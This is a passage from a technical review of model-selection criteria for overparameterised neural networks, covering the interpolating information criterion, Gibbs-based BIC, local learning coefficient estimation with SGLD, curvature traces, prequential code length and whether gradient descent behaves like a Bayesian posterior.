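$$\mathrm{IIC} = \frac{2k-p(k-n)}{n}\log\lVert\hat\theta\rVert_p + \frac1n\log\det XX^\top + \frac{p-2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log|\hat\theta_j| + K_1$$

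and for $p=1$, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, it is

$$\mathrm{IIC} = 2\log\lVert\hat\theta\rVert_1 + \frac1n\log\det XX^\top - \frac2n\log V + K_2$$

$K_1$ and $K_2$ depend only on $k$, $n$ and $p$. $V$ measures how far the coefficients can move within a limited penalty without changing any training prediction. The theory requires linearly independent training inputs and a unique solution. For $p>2$ it also applies only up to a maximum model size, because larger models have no best prior width. With $p=3$, for example, $k$ can be at most $3n$.

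With $p=2$ or 3, adding random Fourier features lowered the norm term and raised the sharpness term. Hu and Hodgkinson propose this trade-off as the counterpart of the bias-variance trade-off for interpolating models. With $p=1$, both terms fell, so there was no trade-off.

Hu and Hodgkinson then compared the ranking by IIC with the ranking by test error on eight data sets. With $p=2$, the rank correlation was 1.00 on six of them, 0.98 on a set of digits and 0.80 on a set of facial temperature measurements. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the norm term alone ranked the models almost perfectly by size. If the test error fell steadily as features were added, choosing the largest model would have done as well as using the IIC. A test with polynomial features on the temperature data is more informative, because larger models did not keep improving there. The IIC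 also stopped falling steadily, and it roughly followed the test error. Hu and Hodgkinson call their evidence "far from conclusive".

### A PAC-Bayes version

Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, connect the score to test error through the PAC-Bayes objective described earlier. Let $L(\theta)$ be the expected squared error on a new example. With one output per example, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and apart from terms that vanish in the limit,

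$$\mathbb{E}_q[L(\theta)] \le \frac{1+\log 2\pi+\mathrm{IIC}}{2} + \frac P2 + \frac1n\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the posterior as its temperature falls to zero, and $P$ measures how much the loss varies between examples at the prior's peak. The assumptions are similar to those for the IIC, but $R(\hat\theta)$ must also stay bounded as $n$ grows.

The inequality as printed cannot hold for every choice of units for the labels. In linear regression, dividing all the labels by ten lowers the IIC by 4.6 and its contribution to the bound by 2.3. Repeating this eventually makes the right side negative, which is impossible for an upper bound on a squared error. The problem appears to be that the derivation uses minus the log of the evidence in place of the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior. The KL divergence grows without limit as the temperature falls to zero, whereas minus the log of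 the evidence stays finite but changes with the units. The ranking of models does not depend on the units, so the theorem may still help to explain why a low IIC goes with a low test error, but it gives no numerical guarantee, and the paper reports no experiments.

### Gibbs-based AIC and BIC

Chen and colleagues keep the original aims of AIC and BIC and avoid the large-sample approximation. For parameters drawn from the posterior, with log loss and $\beta=1$, their criteria are

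$$\mathrm{AIC}^+ = \text{training loss} + I_{\mathrm{SKL}}, \qquad \mathrm{BIC}^+ = \text{training loss} + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $q$ is the posterior, $p$ is the prior and $I_{\mathrm{SKL}}$ is the symmetrised information described earlier. The identities behind these formulas hold for any $k$ and $n$. Because $I_{\mathrm{SKL}}$ depends on the unknown source of the data, Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the test loss from held-out data in practice and concentrate on BIC⁺.

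They work out its penalty for a random-feature model, a network with two layers whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Training changes only the second layer, so the model is linear in its trained weights. With a normal prior of variance $v$ on each weight, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert^2}{2v} + \frac12\sum_{i}\Big[\log(1+e_i)-\frac{e_i}{1+e_i}\Big]$$

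where $\hat w$ is the posterior mean and $e_i$ is the information that the data carry about direction $i$, relative to the prior. If $k$ is larger than $n$, at most $n$ of the $e_i$ are above zero, and the remaining directions add nothing. Chen and colleagues' theorem gives the limit of this penalty when $k$ and $n$ grow in a fixed ratio, for certain activation functions.

One test of the criterion used 200 simulated observations with 400 inputs. Test error peaked at 200 features, then eventually fell below its lowest value among the smaller models. Classical BIC selected a model of moderate size, so it missed the later drop in error. WBIC also failed to track the evidence when the prior was wide. BIC⁺ selected a large model but did not show double descent, so it did not indicate the peak in test error.

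The mismatch between BIC⁺ and the test loss depended strongly on the prior. Some of it may have arisen because the model assumed a noise standard deviation of 0.05 when the true value was about 0.32. The mismatch may not be a problem with Bayesian methods in general, since *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) argues that the risk of Bayesian estimators can have a second descent too.

### Which proposals have reached deep networks

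The effective parameter count is the only one of these proposals that researchers have computed for networks with every layer trained, and those networks were small:

| Proposal | Models in the tests |
|---|---|
| Effective parameter count | Trees, boosting, random-feature regression; small networks |
| Interpolating Information Criterion | Random Fourier features on MNIST |
| Versions for other norms | Random Fourier features on eight data sets; polynomials on one |
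| PAC-Bayes version | None |
| Gibbs-based BIC | Random features on simulated data |

Hu and Hodgkinson write that the original IIC applies to "virtually all large-scale neural network models in practice", which describes the theory's intended scope. Models with random features don't learn their own features during training, so success on them is weak evidence that the score would rank trained networks correctly.

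## Can the complexity of a trained network be measured instead of counted?

Researchers can estimate how complex a trained network is by randomly disturbing its weights and recording how much the loss rises. If the rise is small, many nearby settings of the weights perform about equally well, so specifying one takes little information. This works well for ranking networks of the same design, but the absolute values depend on how the researcher runs the sampling. Treating them as part of a free energy also requires a posterior, which ordinary training does not sample from.

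### Sampling around the trained weights

Watanabe's learning coefficient depends on every parameter setting that the prior allows. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) restricts it to settings near one local minimum $\theta^*$ of the expected loss. The local learning coefficient $\lambda(\theta^*)$ is the exponent in Watanabe's volume law, applied only to the volume near $\theta^*$. Apart from logarithmic corrections, halving a small tolerance on the loss divides the volume of acceptable weights by $2^\lambda$, so specifying them takes $\lambda$ more bits.

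To estimate it, Lau and colleagues sample from a Gibbs posterior with an extra term that holds the samples near the trained network:

$$q(\theta) \propto \exp\Big\{-\beta L(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big\},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n}$$

Here $L$ is the total training loss and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull towards $\theta^*$. WBIC, the average loss at this temperature, is about the best loss plus $\lambda\log n$. Subtracting the loss at $\theta^*$ and dividing by $\log n$ therefore leaves an estimate of $\lambda$:

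$$\hat\lambda = \beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_q[L(\theta)] - L(\theta^*)\big)$$

The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{\epsilon}{2}\big(\beta\nabla L(\theta)+\gamma(\theta-\theta^*)\big) + \text{normal noise of variance }\epsilon$$

Each sampling step estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, so it takes about as much computation as a training step. For ResNet-18, Lau and colleagues took 3,000 steps from the trained weights, with batches of 2,048 images, and averaged the loss over the last 300 steps.

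### How the settings affect the estimate

The estimate depends on $\gamma$ and $n$ even with a perfect sampler. A direction in which the total loss has curvature $c$ adds $\tfrac12\,\beta c/(\beta c+\gamma)$ to the estimate. For M1, the model with a free mean and 100 observations, $\beta c$ is 21.7. The estimate is 0.48 with $\gamma=1$, close to the true value of 0.5, but 0.09 with $\gamma=100$.

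For M2, whose mean is the product $ab$, the true coefficient at $a=b=0$ is also 0.5. If the data average exactly zero and $\gamma=1$, the estimate is 0.29 with 100 observations and only 0.42 with a million. The estimator leaves out the logarithm in the volume law, so it converges very slowly at such a point.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient of a small language model with $\gamma=100$, and weighted the loss as if the data set held only $n=100$ passages. They used a small $n$ because a large one forces the sampler to take tiny steps and therefore run longer. At these settings, a direction adds half its full amount to the estimate only if the average loss has a curvature of 4.6 along it, and much flatter directions add amounts roughly proportional to their curvature. The estimate therefore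 partly measures curvature, although the exact coefficient does not, as Hoogland and colleagues stress.

Imperfect sampling adds further errors. If the steps are too small, the sampler does not spread out fully and the estimate of complexity is too low. If they are too large, the estimate is too high or diverges. The sampler can also move into a region with lower loss than the starting point, which gives a negative estimate. Lau and colleagues removed the rare negative and divergent runs from their ResNet results by hand.

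*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) shows how much calibration can matter. For one small network, the estimate was 116.7 ± 2.2 with settings tuned to that network and 157 ± 57 with settings carried over from another. For a single inactive unit, no setting gave a positive estimate. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the local volume more directly. Its method replaces the loss with the KL divergence between outputs, so the network doesn't have to be at a minimum. The method also needs far fewer samples.

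### Checks against exact answers

Deep linear networks provide a test because Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for their learning coefficient. These networks multiply the input by several matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function in between, so they compute only linear functions, but their weights are highly redundant.

Lau and colleagues generated 54 to 100 random networks in each of six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million, and used smaller sampling steps for the larger networks. The estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely, whether the sampler started from a constructed solution or from one that training had found.

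In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out a gap in this test. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all perfect solutions, but a randomly chosen solution can have a higher one. They built solutions whose own coefficients they could compute exactly, but for ordinary solutions, as opposed to specially redundant ones, the calculation was feasible only up to about 10,000 parameters.

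Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at the ordinary solutions but consistently too low at the most redundant ones. At step sizes where its average error was near zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that gives each weight its own step size, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks more reliably, but its estimates were systematically too high at the ordinary solutions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a preconditioned sampler of this kind for transformers, the networks behind most language models.

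No theorem guarantees that these samplers work here. With two or more layers, the loss of a deep linear network grows faster than quadratically, which violates the assumptions of the standard convergence proofs. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open problem. Their tests also show that when the steps are too large, the preconditioned sampler fails visibly, while plain SGLD can return a wrong number that looks plausible.

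### What the coefficient detects in trained networks

In Lau and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, the training loss reached zero under most settings, so it could not distinguish the networks, but the estimated coefficient could. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each gave a lower coefficient and a higher test accuracy. The experiments varied one setting at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds. They show that the coefficient and test accuracy are correlated, but not that a lower coefficient causes higher accuracy.

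For a network with 1.86 million parameters trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, the estimated coefficient was around 1,000. The leading penalty in the Bayes free energy would be about 11,000 nats, or 0.18 per image, compared with 10.3 million nats, or 171 per image, under BIC. Under BIC this network would score worse than guessing, as ResNet-18 did earlier. With the measured penalty it scores better than guessing, and it would still do so if the true coefficient were ten times larger.

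Hoogland and colleagues followed the estimate through the training of a two-layer transformer with about three million parameters. They divided training into stages wherever the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the network's behaviour and attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Prediction from the current token alone |
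| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of several tokens; use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads began to find earlier copies of the current token and predict what had followed them |

These four stages appeared with all five random seeds. Hoogland and colleagues found no clear change in a fifth, later stage. The estimate fell during the third stage, so complexity did not increase throughout training. Measuring every checkpoint took about 200 hours on one graphics processor.

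*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, notes that the coefficient can distinguish between models with similar training losses. According to Levine, safety researchers care about this because many algorithms can fit the same training data, and understanding an AI system requires knowing which one training selected.

### Traces of curvature

Several older measures need no sampling. Lau and colleagues note that if a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction replaces the Gibbs posterior, the average rise in loss is about $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. When the pull $\gamma$ dominates, their estimator reduces to a constant times this trace.

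The Hessian trace has a serious weakness: it can differ between parameter settings that give the same predictions. In M2, the settings $a=b=0.447$ and $a=2$, $b=0.1$ both give a mean of 0.2, but the trace per observation is 0.4 at the first and 4.0 at the second. The exact learning coefficient is the same at both. Lau and colleagues rescaled the layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude without changing the estimated coefficient, though they had to adjust the sampler by hand for each rescaling.

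Takeuchi's trace, $\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$, avoids this problem by dividing the gradient noise by the curvature. With M2's flat direction left out, the trace is 1 at both settings, which is the correct optimism. But at $a=b=0$ the trace is 0, as is the rank of $J$.

The evidence for Takeuchi's trace in networks is mixed. In 2020 Valentin Thomas and colleagues found that it tracked the gap between training and test loss in small networks much better than flatness did. Hiroki Naganuma and colleagues later trained more than 5,000 networks and found that the trace correlated well with this gap only when a network trained much like a model that is linear in its weights. This fits the theory, since a linear approximation removes the changes in rank that make a network singular.

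Curvature alone also missed most of the stage boundaries in a second transformer, which Hoogland and colleagues trained to solve regression problems from examples in its input. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues showed only one of the four boundaries that the coefficient did. Those statistics depend mostly on the directions with the sharpest curvature, while redundancy lies mostly in the flat ones.

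### Code length from one pass over the data

A trained network can also serve as a compression method, and the length of the compressed data then measures fit and complexity together. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of labels using the network's current probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train on that batch in exactly the same way. They repeat this for every batch. The sender never transmits the weights, so the total length is the sum of the losses on each batch just before training on it.

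The evidence can also be calculated by predicting each observation from the earlier ones, so a one-pass code can come close to the negative log evidence in length. A variational code exceeds it by the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. For M2 with a true product of 0.5 and a million observations, a one-pass code that predicts each observation from the average of the earlier ones is about 7.8 nats longer than the best fit would give, compared with 7.2 for the exact evidence and 13.6 for a factorised $q$. The one-pass code can predict well without an accurate description of all the weights that could produce its predictions.

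Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier showed in 2018 how large this difference can be for image classifiers. Encoding the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 takes 166 kilobits with uniform guessing, about 89 with their best variational code, and about 45 with their best running code, which retrained the network at intervals. The variational figure therefore reflected a poor approximation to the posterior as well as the complexity of the task.

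The running loss also gives a separate figure for complexity. Suppose a language model with 100 million parameters reads a billion tokens once, with an average running loss of 3.0 nats per token, and the final network would average 2.8 on the same tokens. The excess is 200 million nats, or 2 nats per parameter, compared with 10.4 under BIC. This figure describes the whole training run rather than the final weights, so a slower learning rate can lengthen the code even if training ends at an equally good network.

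Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use a related division to measure data. Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from a data set. Ohzeki (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, describes finding the predictor that minimises the length of its own code plus that of the data, within a computing budget. The length of the predictor's code is the epiplexity, and the remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy.

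The output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity but high time-bounded entropy, because an observer with limited computing power cannot predict it. Finzi and colleagues report that their estimates of epiplexity tracked performance on later tasks. They propose using it to choose training data, not to choose between models.

The learning coefficient also appears in a bound on code length. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, study a universal code that averages over all computer programs. They construct a single program whose output probabilities match a model's evidence to within 1.65 nats, whatever the number of observations. The universal code's length is therefore at most the best loss plus $\lambda\log n$, apart from lower-order terms and a constant for describing the model. This is only an upper bound, because some other program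 may compress the data better.

### Does gradient descent behave like a posterior?

The estimated coefficient describes the loss around a set of weights, regardless of how training found them. The posterior matters if someone also claims that training tends to find weights with low coefficients, or that a network will end up in the region with the lowest free energy.

Near each local minimum, the free energy is about $L(\theta^*)+\lambda(\theta^*)\log n$. Suppose one minimum has a loss 0.01 nats per observation lower than another, but its $\lambda$ is higher by 10. A posterior would favour the simpler minimum up to about 9,100 observations and the better-fitting one after that. Hoogland and colleagues based their idea of stages on such switches. They cite experiments in which Bayesian sampling and gradient descent both moved abruptly between solutions in small autoencoders, which are networks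 that compress and reconstruct their inputs. They describe the general connection between the two processes as unexplained.

In M2, the result of gradient descent can differ from the posterior. Gradient descent with very small steps and no noise leaves $a^2-b^2$ unchanged. If it starts from $a=1$ and $b=0$, with data that average 0.2, it settles near $a=1.02$ and $b=0.20$ and stays there however long it runs. A posterior would spread along the whole curve $ab=0.2$. Only noise can move gradient descent along that curve, so how closely it matches the posterior depends on the noise that small batches add.

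In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model this noise by treating late training as diffusion through a porous material, where redundant regions trap the weights. If the weights reach a steady state and the rate of diffusion $D$ is roughly constant nearby, the distribution of the weights is proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)/(nD)}$. This is a Gibbs posterior with a flat prior and $\beta=1/(nD)$. On this account, a free energy determines where gradient descent tends to settle, but its temperature depends on the local geometry and the training method.

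To test the theory, they trained many identical small networks on points arranged in two crescents and grouped the solutions into clusters. Gradient descent favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After the theory's correction, the two distributions differed by a KL divergence of only 0.009 nats. However, they chose the correction's length scale after comparing how well different values fitted. The "Bayesian" distribution also came from SGLD, so the result shows agreement between two noisy gradient methods on a very easy problem.

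Hennick and De Baerdemacker's tests on larger networks provide weaker evidence about the coefficient $\lambda$. The theory predicts that the spectral dimension cannot exceed $\lambda$. The weights move away from their starting point as a power of time, and the spectral dimension is calculated as $2\lambda$ times the exponent. The prediction therefore holds whenever the exponent is at most one half, whatever $\lambda$ is. The measured exponents ranged from 0.001 to 0.49, which supports slow diffusion but does not test the role of $\lambda$. The theory also does not explicitly cover Adam and similar optimisers, which are used to train most language models.

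Earlier work supports the same conclusion, with similar limits. Stephan Mandt and colleagues derived a Bayesian interpretation of gradient descent in 2016, but only for quadratic minima. In 2020, Chris Mingard and colleagues found a close relationship between gradient descent and Bayesian inference in experiments. The evidence supports the view that both tend to lead to large regions of good weights, but it is too weak to justify replacing one distribution with the other when calculating a free energy.

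### Ohzeki's criterion for training that stops early

Ohzeki proposes a version of WBIC that does not require training to reach a posterior. Imagine running the same noisy training method many times for a fixed number of steps. The final weights have some distribution $q_R$, where $R$ stands for the method and its computing budget. Ohzeki writes it as

$$q_R(\theta) \propto e^{-nL_R(\theta)}\,\varphi_R(\theta)$$

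where $\varphi_R$ is a smooth factor that acts as a prior and $L_R$ is an "effective loss" per observation. If $L_R$ has a convergent power series near the weights that matter, Watanabe's theory applies to it. The usual coefficient becomes $\lambda_R$, which depends on the training method and budget, and the new criterion is

$$\mathrm{WBIC}_R = \mathbb{E}_{R,\beta}[nL_R(\theta)] \approx nL_{R,\min}+\lambda_R\log n,\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}$$

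Two training methods can therefore give the same architecture different scores. Ohzeki calls the effective loss a modelling assumption, "not a theorem for arbitrary learning dynamics", and reports no experiments.

The expansion also needs an effective loss that settles down as $n$ increases, which in M1 requires longer training. Suppose the mean starts from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and Ohzeki's noisy update is applied to the 100 observations with a learning rate of 0.1. After 50 steps, the final means have a standard deviation of 0.103, close to the posterior's 0.100. After ten steps, it is 0.36. With a million observations, ten steps would still leave it at 0.35, although the posterior's would be 0.001. If the number of steps stays fixed, the distribution stops narrowing as the data grow, so there is no $\log n$ penalty.

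The effective loss is also hard to obtain. It is derived from the probability density of the final weights, which nobody can compute directly for a large network, and its definition fixes it only up to an additive constant. That constant does not affect $\lambda_R$, but it is multiplied by $n$ in the total score. Ohzeki's formulas do not specify the constant, so two models' total scores cannot be compared until someone relates the effective loss to the actual loss. Ohzeki suggests estimating $\lambda_R$ by sampling around the end points of many training runs, which is closer to what researchers can already do.

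### Comparing two trained networks

The safest use of the local learning coefficient is to compare two networks with the same architecture, data and sampler settings, after checking that the sampling has levelled off for both. If the estimates differ by much more than they vary between repeated runs, the network with the lower estimate probably has more nearby weights that work almost as well. With 50,000 training examples, a difference of 100 in the coefficient changes the free energy by 1,082 nats. The network with the higher coefficient would offset this if its training loss were 0.022 nats per example lower.

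The coefficient does not give either network's test error, because Watanabe's result that the excess loss is about $\lambda/n$ applies to predictions averaged over a posterior, not to one trained network. A falling coefficient can also accompany worse predictions on unusual inputs, as in Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer. Late in training, its coefficient dropped sharply and it kept improving on typical inputs, but its predictions for unusually large inputs got worse.

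Comparisons between architectures are harder to interpret, because the coefficient measures how difficult a function is for a particular model to represent. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight, $w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ returns its input and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The simple function, at $w=1$, has a coefficient of $\tfrac12$. The lookup table, at $w=0$, has a coefficient of only $\tfrac1{16}$, because small changes to $w$ there barely affect the output. They expect the coefficient to be less misleading for real networks, but have not proved this.
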